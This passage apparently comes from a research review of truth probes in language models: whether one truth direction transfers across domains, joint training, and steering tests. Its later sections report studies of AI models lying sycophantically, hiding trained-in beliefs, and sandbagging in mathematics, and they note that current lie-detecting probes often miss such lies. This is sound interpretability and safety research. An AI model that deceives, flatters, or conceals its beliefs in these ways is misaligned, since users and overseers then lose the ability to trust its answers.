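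This fits the idea that a model uses a shared form mainly when it has to reach a verdict. To answer the same question about a sum and a city, it needs to turn both verdicts into the same few words, so the common direction might represent the answer the model is preparing to give. That would explain the better transfer, but it would make the direction less useful for detecting an answer the model does not accept.

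In the Llama models, the improvement appeared when probes trained on arithmetic were tested on simple facts, while in the Gemma models it was larger when probes trained on the counting tasks were tested on simple facts. No instruction made probes trained on simple facts work well on the harder counting tasks.

### Truth of statements and correctness of answers

The strongest claims against a common representation come from experiments with a different design. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers trained probes to predict this mark from the answering model's activations at the end of the answer.

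Some probes transferred well, especially between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two sets of general-knowledge questions whose probe directions had a cosine above 0.7. For most pairs of tasks, the cosine was below 0.5 and transfer was usually much worse. Probes trained on biology or mathematics did particularly badly on other tasks. When Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, the probes accepted 34% of the wrong answers on average. In a fifth of the trials, they accepted 69% or more.

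Azizian and colleagues describe the directions as largely orthogonal and think this explains the poor transfer. But a cosine just under 0.5 is an angle of slightly more than 60 degrees, well short of a right angle. The correlation between cosine similarity and transfer was 0.59, so cosine similarity accounted for about 35% (0.59²) of the variation in transfer. A better measure might account for much of the rest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation, and the version that weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it accounted for 98%.

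A second kind of evidence comes from Azizian and colleagues, who trained probes that were penalized for using many of the numbers in an activation. Probes for most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several numbers carry the same information, such a probe tends to keep one and drop the others. Two probes could therefore rely on the same information while using different numbers.

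Probes do sometimes fail to transfer, but it isn't obvious that these failures concern belief. Suppose a model thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so when asked. A probe that detects what the model accepts should output "true", while a probe trained to detect correct answers should output "false". To succeed, the second probe has to detect some sign that the model is likely to be wrong, such as uncertainty. Those signs could easily differ between tasks, since an unfamiliar name and a slip in a long calculation are different sources of error.

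A model might, however, represent its estimate of how likely each answer is to be true in the same way for every subject. Its wrong answers would then tend to get lower estimates than its right ones, and a probe trained on one task should work to some extent on the others. The results of Azizian and colleagues count against a strong shared signal of this kind, at least in the two layers they examined. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model marks the claims it accepts in a common way.

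A lying model, unlike a mistaken one, gives an answer that it does not accept. In *Truth is Universal*, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct played roles such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. The classifier based on t_G, trained only on simple statements, was about 94% accurate at telling clear lies from clearly truthful replies. An ordinary linear probe was only 79% accurate, although both had scored about 94% on statements about new topics. So a probe that works on statements may not work on a model's own replies, even when both tests concern something the model has reason to know.

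In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than chance at detecting what the paper calls sycophantic lying. In these cases, the model changed its answer to a science question after a user who claimed expertise stated a different one. The probes missed a lie if the model was only being agreeable, but if it took the user's expertise as evidence and changed its mind, a probe that reads belief should not have flagged the new answer.

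Another test in the same work used a prompt instructing the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted true statements as lies because they broke the user's expectation. A probe that tracks plain truth should do badly by that standard, so its failure there is not evidence against a common representation of truth.

Experiments with questions also differ in whether the model writes the answer or is given one to read. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the correct and incorrect answers. Probes trained on one of five sets of questions still transferred poorly to the others, with AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66, so the difference between reading and writing doesn't explain all the failures. The probe's training data may also matter.

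Bao and colleagues had better results with probes trained on simple statements about six topics. They tested these probes on questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, with each question paired with one correct and one incorrect answer. The probes generally did better on these questions than probes trained on MMLU itself. They also worked when the relevant information was in a passage the model had just read, so they may detect whether an answer fits the text as well as whether it is true of the world.

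Bao and colleagues consider this good generalization, while Poulis and colleagues describe it as weaker than the transfer to statements with "and" and "or". One practical test supports the more cautious description. The model gave 20 answers to each question in a set from TriviaQA, and 55% of the answers were correct. A probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones, so it was only of some use as a filter.

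### Which failures count against uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein let researchers choose the layer, so a probe's failure on negated facts at layer 7 does not count against uniformity if a probe at layer 25 works on both negated and unnegated facts. The failure is instead a reason to check more than one layer. The same applies to the finding that arithmetic becomes readable at later layers than simple facts, since researchers can use the later layer if it still encodes whether simple facts are true.

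Differences between prompts are a more serious limitation. If a probe works only when the model has to judge a statement, researchers can put every statement into the same prompt and treat this as part of their method. That could satisfy the uniformity requirement when claims are tested one at a time. It would not be enough for an agent in the middle of a task, because a probe developed with that prompt might not work on the activations that guide the agent's next action.

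Some probes may fail on a new domain because the model lacks the relevant information. Even a probe trained on sums with three operations had an AUROC of only 0.59 on such sums when the prompt asked whether they were correct. The model may not have worked out the answers, in which case a probe shouldn't be expected to find them. A failure of uniformity requires that the information be available in both domains but that no single method can recover it from both.

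The inverted probes in OLMo 2 and Apertus are better evidence, because other probes could read the truth of negated statements perfectly at the same depth. But this result comes from only one depth, and from base models that had not yet been trained as assistants. In finished models, the counting tasks are a more persistent problem. Probes transferred poorly to the harder counting tasks at four depths between 60% and 90% of the way through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with all five prompts that Poulis and colleagues tried. A probe trained on the five-city lists could recover much of the information needed for that task, so missing information explains only part of the failure. These results count against any method that learns a truth direction from simple facts and relies on it for counting, but another direction might still work for both.

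## What happens when one probe is trained on many domains

If a probe trained on one domain fails on another, some other direction may still work in both. Researchers can look for one by training a single probe on several domains at once.

Marks and Tegmark trained a probe for Llama-2-13B on statements of the form "x is larger than y". According to the figures in *How High Is 0.6?*, it classified only 7% of statements of the form "x is smaller than y" correctly. When two numbers differ, one form is true and the other is false, so a probe that responds to whether x is the larger number gets the second form backwards. A probe trained on both forms can't rely on which number is larger. Their probe trained on both forms correctly classified 97% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where a classifier given only the wording scored 49%.

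### A shared direction that a probe can miss

Suppose a model's activations contain three numbers, g, c and a. True statements raise g by 1 and false ones lower it by 1, whether they are about cities or arithmetic. In the same way, c shifts by 3 for statements about cities only, and a shifts by 3 for statements about arithmetic only. All three numbers also vary for reasons unrelated to truth. The standard deviation of this noise is 0.2 for g. For c, it is 1 on cities and 3 on arithmetic, and for a it is the reverse. When the model reads about arithmetic, c therefore varies a lot but carries no information about truth.

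A difference-of-means probe uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one. For cities, the averages are (−1, −3, 0) and (1, 3, 0), so the direction is (1, 3, 0). For arithmetic, it is (1, 0, 3). The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.1.

On arithmetic statements, the city probe's score is g + 3c. The gap between the average scores of true and false statements is 2, all of it from g. The noise in 3c has a standard deviation of 9, so the gap is about 0.22 times the spread, and the AUROC is Φ(0.22/√2), or about 0.56. Yet g alone separates true from false almost perfectly in both domains, because its gap is ten times its spread. The low cosine and poor transfer therefore don't show that the model encodes truth differently in the two domains.

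A researcher could have found this out from the city statements alone by correcting for noise. When the noise in each number is independent, the correction is to divide each component of the direction by the variance of its noise. The first component becomes 1/0.2², or 25, and the second remains 3.

| Direction (g, c, a) | How the researcher finds it | AUROC on cities | AUROC on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
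| (1, 3, 0) | Difference of means, from cities | Above 0.999 | 0.56 |
| (25, 3, 0) | Corrected for noise, from cities | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Uses g alone | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |

This model seems to fail uniformity with one kind of probe but passes with the other, even though both were trained on the same statements. Since a single decoding method works in both domains, the model satisfies the requirement, and the first result reflects a poor choice of probe.

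Correcting for noise isn't always enough. If the noise on g also had a standard deviation of 1, the correction would give (1, 3, 0) again, and the researcher would need statements from another domain to discover that c is informative only for cities.

### Training on 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on a large scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They collected 49 datasets of correct and incorrect responses, covering 17 kinds of task. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks and tested them on eight datasets from the other three (sentence completion, short factual answers and summarization). The probes received the outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. The table gives average accuracy on the eight test datasets for LLaMA2-7b-chat. Guessing would score 50%.

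| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69% | 70% |
| All datasets, including examples from the test datasets | 79% | 72% |

The logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was right 82% of the time on that dataset, but it had mostly learned something peculiar to it. Variety in the training data mattered much more than quantity. Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, while ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

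The test tasks were absent from the main training set, so this is direct evidence that a direction learned from many domains can work in new ones. But the effect is modest. The probe was about five points more accurate than asking the model whether an answer was correct, which gave 65% accuracy. Difference-of-means probes did better on two other models, reaching 74% on LLaMA2-13b-chat and 77% on Mistral-7b. All three models date from 2023.

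Probes did better when their training data included the test datasets, which suggests that signals specific to single datasets remained. On a set of news summaries, the logistic regression probe's accuracy rose from 64% to 90% when its training data included examples from the same set. Some of these signals may be unrelated to truth. GPT models wrote many of the incorrect responses, for example, and a probe could learn to recognize their style.

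Difference-of-means probes did badly in the invented model, but here they transferred slightly better than logistic regression. Liu and colleagues think difference-of-means probes are less likely to pick up accidental features of the training data. So no single kind of probe is reliably the best choice, and failing to find a common direction with one kind is weak evidence that none exists.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

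In February 2026, Zhuofan Josh Ying, Shauli Ravfogel, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Peter Hase published a broader set of experiments in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled five kinds of statement:

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
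| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information", followed by "This is not wrong" |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the first four kinds of statement, about 1,200 of each, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. They took 4,000 ethical examples from an existing dataset. Each factual statement appeared as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's reply to "Please tell me a fact". The probe received the layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply.

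Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. They also worked on some existing tests of deception, in which a model has a goal that encourages it to lie. These figures may slightly overstate the method's performance, because Ying's team chose the layer and probe type that transferred best between these same five kinds.

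Nearly all the probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contained the sycophantic answers, where the model had changed its response to agree with a supposed expert. The matching honest cases used the same biography and question, but the expert agreed with the model's original answer. The other was the expectation-inverted set, where true statements counted as lies because a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

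A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds. Reversing its answers would give about 0.72, so it had partly learned to detect truth with the opposite sign, as we should expect from the reversed labels.

Ying's team then trained one probe on all the domains together. In each domain, including the two kinds of lie, it did about as well as the best probe trained on a single domain. They conclude that the single-domain probes transferred poorly because they had failed to find the general direction. They saw a similar pattern of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

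A direction that works on the expectation-inverted set cannot simply represent truth, because the probe has to give "Paris is in France" a high score after an ordinary request for a fact and a low score after the instruction to be dishonest. It might be detecting whether the reply is what the user expects. The joint probe is therefore good evidence of a common signal for honesty, as these labels define it, but weaker evidence of a common mark of acceptance. The sycophantic set doesn't raise this problem, because its labels depend on whether the model departed from its own earlier answer.

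The sycophantic labels have a different weakness. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer in this way only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been more confident. This is consistent with the model sometimes sincerely changing its mind. Ying's team tried to address this by keeping only cases where the model had given its first answer a probability above one half or, in another version, where that answer was correct. The results were nearly the same, but neither filter rules out a sincere change of mind.

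### What the similarity between probes measures

Poor transfer between two domains is easier to interpret if the geometry of the probes explains it. In these experiments, cosine similarity weighted by how the data vary explained nearly all the variation in transfer, while ordinary cosine similarity explained little more than half. Activations in the 70B model have 8,192 dimensions, but the data varied mainly along fewer than 200 directions, so most dimensions barely affect a probe's score. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted version explained at least 95% of the variation, while the ordinary version sometimes explained as little as 1%.

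A short calculation helps to explain why the fit is so close. Let *d* be the difference between the average true and average false activations in the test domain, and *M* the covariance matrix there. The linear probe that best separates the two groups, for bell-shaped data with equal spreads, has the direction v = M⁻¹d. For any other probe *u*, u·Mv is then equal to u·d, the gap between the average scores that *u* gives to true and false statements. Dividing by the two square roots in the formula gives

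weighted similarity = (separation achieved by *u*) / (best possible separation)

where "separation" means the gap divided by the spread of all the scores. The weighted similarity therefore measures what fraction of the available separation the transferred probe achieves, and a probe's AUROC depends on its separation too. Real probes only approximate the ideal *v*, but it is not surprising that the measure predicts transfer well.

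The weighted similarity between two probes cannot establish whether a third direction would work in both domains. On the arithmetic statements of the invented model, the similarity is about 0.11 for the two difference-of-means probes and about 0.94 for the two noise-corrected probes, although the shared coordinate g is present in both cases. Researchers also need labelled statements from the test domain to train *v*, so they can use this measure to explain a failed transfer but not to predict one where they have no labels.

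### Removing directions one at a time

A probe trained on one domain usually mixes signals that many domains share with signals found only in its own. To separate them, Ying's team trained a probe on all domains, removed each activation's component along that probe's direction, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this, and each round produced a direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the invented model, if the probe corrected for noise, the first round would find something close to *g*. After that was removed, *c* would be useful only for cities and *a* only for arithmetic.

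The real model had several general directions. The first five each did well in every domain, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a scenario about insider trading. The researchers next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. After they had removed more than a dozen shared directions, probes trained on a single domain still worked in that domain, but most did no better than chance in others. The model therefore also had signals that marked truth in only one domain, which the ordinary transfer tests had barely shown.

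LEACE, a different erasure method, changes the activations so that no linear probe can classify a chosen domain better than chance. Ying's team erased one kind of truth at a time and trained new probes on the remaining kinds. These probes still classified their own domains perfectly, so none of them had needed the erased information. Their transfer to other domains became uneven, and the pattern depended on which kind of truth had been erased.

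To see how such a pattern reveals partial sharing, suppose that erasing logical truth stopped a definitional probe from working on ethical statements but not on empirical ones. Definitional and ethical truth would then seem to share a signal that logical truth also used, while definitional and empirical truth shared a signal that it did not. Ying's team put this idea into a formula. They treated the transfer from domain A to domain B as a sum over every group of domains that includes both:

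transfer(A, B) ≈ sum of w(A, group) over all groups containing A and B

Here w(A, group) is how heavily A's probe relies on the signals shared by all the domains in that group and no others. After domain E is erased, the sum covers only groups that do not include E. They then looked for the smallest total amount of shared signal that would fit all the transfer results, before and after erasure. The largest amounts went to groups of three to six domains.

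Ying's team overstate the case when they call this a mathematical validation of their view, because the formula assumes that erasing a domain destroys every signal it shares with others. LEACE guarantees only that linear probes fail on the erased domain. The selective failures are still good evidence that different domains share different signals.

On their view, the same model has general, partly shared and domain-specific truth directions. This is consistent with uniformity, since a model can have many ways of marking truth in particular domains and still have one that works in all of them. But it makes the claim that a model "has a truth direction" less informative unless a researcher also says which domains that direction covers.

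### How further training changes the directions

Training a base model to be an assistant can change how broadly truth directions generalize. Ying's team trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements and tested them on sycophantic answers. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and 8B Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their assistant versions. The probe direction for sycophancy was also closer to the directions for the other kinds of truth in the base models. A 3B Llama model and two Qwen models followed the same pattern, but in the Qwen models this difference in closeness appeared only when the researchers restricted the size of the probe's weights more strongly.

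Ying's team suggest that this separation may help explain why assistants flatter users more than base models do. Their comparison shows that the geometry changes with further training, but not that the geometry causes the flattery.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) disputes the view that sycophancy and lying have separate mechanisms. In twelve models, 40–87% of the attention heads that ranked highest for one also ranked highest for the other. Within the shared heads, the directions for sycophancy and lying had cosines between 0.43 and 0.81, so they were related but not the same, as one would expect if the two kinds of falsehood share part of their signal. A probe trained on one could then transfer badly to the other despite the shared component.

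The comparison between base models and assistants means that uniformity found in one version of a model may not hold in the next. A developer who had shown that a probe worked across many domains would have to test it again after each substantial round of training. Liu and colleagues found a more favourable result when they trained LLaMA2-7b-chat to judge whether answers were correct. Their logistic regression probe, which they did not retrain, was 69% accurate on the original model and 75% accurate on the new one. However, that training rewarded the model for tracking correctness, while training an assistant also rewards it for pleasing users.

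### Testing all four criteria together

Most probing experiments test accuracy and transfer but not Herrmann and Levinstein's other requirements. Alessandro Corona Mendozza and Anders Søgaard tested all four requirements in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained linear probes on whole activations and on the outputs of single attention heads.

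Probes on large models reliably distinguished true from false statements, but coherence was only moderate across the models. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of uniformity. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' behavior. The results were especially encouraging for individual attention heads, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that probes were at least three points more accurate on head outputs than on whole activations.

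A direction shared across domains can rank true statements above false ones even when the probe's probabilities are only moderately coherent. Suppose a probe assigns 0.9 to "Paris is in France", 0.4 to "Paris is not in France", 0.3 to "Paris is in Japan" and 0.8 to "Paris is not in Japan". Both truths rank above both falsehoods, so the AUROC is 1. But the probabilities for each sentence and its negation add up to 1.3 and 1.1 instead of 1, so they are not usable as degrees of belief.

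The uniformity result depends on training the probe on varied data, which Herrmann and Levinstein's definition allows. But someone who wants to read a model's beliefs about disputed questions needs a method that also works in domains with no training examples.

### A shared signal or a combination of separate ones

A jointly trained probe can succeed without finding any common signal. If g is removed from the invented model, truth affects only c for cities and only a for arithmetic. A probe with the direction (0, 1, 1) adds c and a. True and false city statements differ by 6 in c, while the combined noise in c and a has a standard deviation of √(1 + 9), or about 3.2. The AUROC is 0.91, and by symmetry it is the same for arithmetic.

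The next table compares this model with the original one. The new domain in the last column has its own number, which truth shifts by 3 in either direction, and the noise in c and a has a standard deviation of 3 in that domain. All the probes are trained jointly on equal numbers of city and arithmetic statements.

| Model | Joint probe | Cities | Arithmetic | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With g | Difference of means | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
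| With g | Corrected for noise | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 | Above 0.999 |
| Without g | Either kind | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

A difference-of-means probe scores nearly the same on cities and arithmetic whether or not the model has a common signal. Scores on the new domain are more informative. The noise-corrected probe works there only because g exists. But the difference-of-means probe almost fails there even when g exists, so failure in a new domain doesn't prove that the domains share nothing.

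The example also separates the two parts of Herrmann and Levinstein's definition, the common representation and the common decoding method. In the model without g, one method decodes truth in both training domains, even though the model has no common representation of truth. With enough dimensions, a probe could combine signals from dozens of domains in the same way. Such a probe might be useful, but there would be no reason to trust its answers about a domain outside its training data.

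Ying's team found that steering with most domain-specific directions improved the model's preference for correct answers, while steering with the general direction did not. They suggest that the general direction may be a superposition of domain-specific ones. Their joint test used new examples from the same domains as the training data, so it shows that a direction works across those domains but not why. The transfer between the five ordinary kinds of truth is stronger evidence of a common signal, because a probe trained on definitions had no ethical or fictional statements from which to learn separate signals.

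Liu and colleagues came closest to the test that matters here by leaving whole tasks out of the training data. Accuracy of about 70% suggests that their probes found something general but would be unsafe to rely on for individual answers. Ying's team also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a detector trained on very varied data.

### New kinds of lie

Evidence from newer models is mixed on whether varied training solves this problem. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Probes trained on one kind of deception had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on new examples of that kind, but often failed on other kinds. In the 27B model, a probe trained on instructed false answers had an AUROC of 0.15 on cases where the model contradicted its own estimated belief. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best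 for the target kind of deception did not help on average.

Changes of style were easier to handle. Probes trained on ordinary replies fell to about chance when the 27B model wrote in styles such as pirate speech or slang, but probes trained on four unusual styles had an average AUROC of 0.98 on four others. However, between 29% and 41% of the training replies labeled deceptive were correct, because the model had not followed the instruction to lie, and the probes scored these replies the same way as real lies. They had probably learned to detect the instruction. Varied training can therefore make a probe more robust without making it better at detecting truth.

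Kumar also rejects the view that deception has a single direction, because the component along which the activations varied most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with more components did much better. This doesn't follow, because a linear probe that combines fifty components still reads the activations along one direction. In the original invented model, g varies least of the three numbers, so a search that started with the greatest variation would reach it last.

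Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on lies that came from training instead of a prompt. They first had to show that a model believed the opposite of what it said, since a model trained to call the sky green might come to believe it or merely repeat it. They found little evidence that seven families of earlier models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. So they trained 13 new models, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion weights, that stated their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but denied them in their answers. One model believed the user was female. It chose feminine word endings when translating the user's sentences into French, but when asked, it said it knew nothing about the user's gender.

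The table gives the detectors' median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Only some of the detectors read activations.

| Detector | What it uses | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judge | The model's written reasoning | 0.82 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations after a follow-up question about lying | 0.65 |
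| Apollo probe | Activations | 0.52 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to unrelated questions | 0.50 |

The two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier had scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies by the original Qwen models. Across 31 models with up to a trillion weights, all four detectors did better on prompted lies as the models became more capable. So the poor results on trained-in lies don't reflect a general failure on large or recent models.

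The Apollo probe was trained on pairs of prompts that encouraged honesty or dishonesty, and the Did-You-Lie probe on replies to a question about lying, so neither learned simply to separate true statements from false ones. The trained models lied about themselves, for example about whether they were deliberately doing badly in mathematics, while the prompted lies were about trivia. Some models were trained to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe also failed when a prompt produced this behaviour, so training alone does not explain its failure. The Did-You-Lie probe worked on the prompted version and got much worse only when the behaviour came from training.

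The results are therefore stronger evidence against current lie detectors than against a common representation of truth. But they weaken the practical argument for uniformity, which depends partly on detecting deception in unfamiliar cases. Cooney and colleagues conclude that these detectors cannot yet support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful alongside other checks.

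One remedy Cooney and colleagues propose is to train detectors on many different models that have learned to lie. Researchers would still need to establish what each model believes before labeling its answers. The reasoning judge did well partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected beliefs that were visible in the written reasoning. If a model concealed a belief there too, researchers would need other evidence of that belief before using the model's answers to train or test a probe.

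## Whether the model uses the common truth direction

A direction could separate true from false statements in every domain without affecting anything the model computes afterwards. Such a direction would satisfy uniformity but fail Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use.

If the common truth direction had no effect on what the model does, it couldn't explain the model's behavior, as people who require a common representation want it to. If the model's output depended instead on a separate direction for each domain, those directions would function as beliefs, which would support the view that belief doesn't require a common representation.

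In the invented model with three numbers, g, c and a, a statement's truth shifts g in both domains, c only for cities and a only for arithmetic. Suppose the model calls a city statement true when c is positive and a sum correct when a is positive, and g has no effect on any later step. A probe could still read truth from g alone in both domains.

### How steering tests for use

To find out whether a direction affects the output, researchers can change the activations along it, a technique called steering:

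1. Choose a layer and a direction d, usually one that a probe has learned.
2. Run the model on a prompt and record the probabilities of the possible outputs.
3. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace the activation h at that layer with h + αd. The number α sets the size of the push, and its sign sets which way the push goes.
4. Let the later layers compute from the changed activation as usual, and compare the new probabilities with the old ones.

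In a 2023 experiment, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, Marks and Tegmark gave a model prompts such as "Determine whether the following statement is true or false: Paris is in France". They moved the model's activations along the truth direction, from the true side to the false side or the reverse, and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". The model came to treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

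The next table shows the results of steering the invented model with pushes large enough to change the sign of c or a. The last direction in the table is the one a difference-of-means probe learns from both domains together.

| Direction (g, c, a) | Answers about cities | Answers about arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| (0, 1, 0) | Change | Unchanged |
| (0, 0, 1) | Unchanged | Change |
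| (1, 1.5, 1.5) | Change | Change |

Steering along the jointly trained direction works in both domains because the direction contains c and a as well as g. The model doesn't use g, which is the only signal the domains share. Successful steering with a jointly trained probe therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses a common representation.

### Other reasons for a changed output

Steering can also change the output by pushing activations outside their normal range. *Inference-Time Intervention*, a steering method from 2023, improved models' scores on TruthfulQA by shifting activations 15 standard deviations along the chosen direction. If values along that direction follow a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 10^50 would lie that far above the average. The later layers then receive activations that ordinary text would practically never produce, so we may learn little from their response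 about how they normally work.

A direction that separates true from false statements may also carry some information about confidence or tone, so pushing activations along it may disturb those features and change the answer. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes a way to limit this damage by changing activations only at tokens where they fall on the wrong side of a boundary. This restored honesty about as well as pushing at every token did, and largely avoided the loss of capability. Researchers can also push by the same amount along random directions for comparison, or check whether the model still does well on unrelated tasks.

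A failure to change the output is no more conclusive, because the push may be too small or applied at the wrong layer, or the model may also store the same information somewhere the push doesn't affect.

### General and domain-specific directions compared

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports a steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B that compared general and domain-specific directions. Ying's team had obtained one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones by removing directions one at a time. To steer with a direction d, they added −2d to the output of the MLP at layer 15, the part of the layer that processes each token's vector separately. They added it to a constant term, so the shift was the same for every token.

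They tested the model on 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified, which they had not used to find the directions. For each question, they paired the correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated

diff = log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the answer after reading the question. They then measured how much steering changed this difference. The average change was +0.05 for the domain-specific directions and −0.07 for the general one.

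These effects are small. If the logarithms are natural, a change of +0.05 multiplies the ratio between the two probabilities by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If a model had given the correct answer three times the probability of the wrong one, this change would raise the ratio to about 3.15. Steering with the general direction would instead lower it to about 2.8.

The effects also depended on how strongly the model favoured the correct answer before steering. Steering made almost no difference in the tenth of questions where the model did worst, mostly favouring the wrong answer. In the tenth where it favoured the correct answer most strongly, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering with the domain-specific directions therefore reinforced the model's correct answers but did not correct its mistakes.

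Ying's team conclude that the model uses most of the domain-specific directions, and that the general one may play no part in making its output truthful. But pushing the general direction did affect the output, whereas pushing g in the invented model would have changed nothing. It raised the probability of both answers, and that of the wrong answer more. The domain-specific directions that worked mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer.

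### The sign of the coefficient

Since α was −2, the push was opposite to d. If d points from truth to falsehood, the push was towards truth, and the general direction made the model worse when it should have made it better. If d points from falsehood to truth, the push was towards falsehood, and a change of −0.07 is what we would expect from a direction that the model uses.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* doesn't state whether d points towards truth or falsehood. It calls lies "positive" when describing the sycophantic answers, but seems to call true claims "positive" when describing the factual statements. Ying's team interpret their result as a push towards truth. This seems more likely, because on the other reading most of the domain-specific directions would have improved the model's answers by pushing it towards falsehood. Their conclusion about the general direction still depends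 on this unstated convention.

### Explanations for the negative effect

Ying's team offer two explanations. One is that the test favoured factual directions. SimpleQA Verified tests factual knowledge, and many of the domain-specific directions came from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophantic answers. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the score even more than the general one, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the general direction might do better on a test that wasn't purely factual.

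Their other explanation is that the general direction is a sum of domain-specific directions, and that only the domain-specific ones influence the output. The general direction can't be a sum of the directions they steered with, because they found those after removing it, so all of them are perpendicular to it. It could still be a sum of the domain-specific signals the model had before the removal.

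But a sum should usually work in the same direction as its parts. Suppose ten domains each have their own signal, at right angles to the others, and the general direction is their sum, scaled to a length of 1. A push along the general direction then moves each signal 1/√10, or about 0.32, times as far as an equal push along that signal alone. If the responses are roughly proportional, steering with the sum should weaken the effect in each domain but not reverse it. Superposition could therefore explain the negative result only if the sycophancy signal also contributed, or if later layers responded unevenly to the push.

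The design of the test may also be partly responsible. The model had no claim to judge, only a question to answer. When it starts to answer, its activations are the same whichever answer the researchers are about to score, and so is the push. Suppose that pushing a common mark of acceptance towards truth makes the model readier to assert anything, and adds the same amount k to the log-probability of both answers. The measured difference is then

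(log P(a⁺) + k) − (log P(a⁻) + k) = log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

so the test would find no effect even though the model used the mark. If the push raised the less likely answer more, the score would fall. This is close to what happened with the general direction, although other explanations also fit.

The choice of layer could also matter. Poulis and colleagues, who studied the instruction-trained version of the same model, found that truth in arithmetic became readable only in much later layers. Layer 15 of 32 may come before the model represents truth in a shared form across subjects. So the experiment is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a common truth direction.

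### Steering results that seem more favourable

Mendozza and Søgaard reached a more positive conclusion in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, where they report that steering along their probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Their probes read whole activations and single attention heads, whereas Ying's team changed the output of an MLP, using directions they had separated into general and specific ones.

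The two results are compatible. An ordinary probe direction can mix general and domain-specific signals, so it can change behaviour even if only the domain-specific ones have any effect, as the jointly trained direction did in the invented model. The two results also use different measures. A direction can reliably change behaviour without making the model better at choosing between a right and a wrong answer, and the general direction that Ying's team tested also had a consistent effect, though a harmful one.

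Mendozza and Søgaard report success on both uniformity and use. Showing that a single representation meets both criteria requires evidence that the same direction transfers across domains and changes behaviour, and that its effect on behaviour comes from what the domains share.

Single directions can have broad effects. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that one honesty direction changed behaviour in four settings unlike the one it came from. It raised the share of honest answers from 53.6% to 81.2% in models instructed to be dishonest, and from 46.2% to 79.4% in models that had become dishonest as a side effect of other training. But honesty concerns whether a model says what it accepts. A model steered to be more honest must still distinguish the claims it accepts from those it rejects, and how it does this could differ between domains.

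### If uniformity and use favour different representations

If further experiments confirm what Ying's team found, the general direction will best meet the uniformity criterion, and the domain-specific directions will best meet the use criterion. Anyone who requires both would then have to decide which matters more. Herrmann and Levinstein don't rank their criteria or explain how to weigh one against another.

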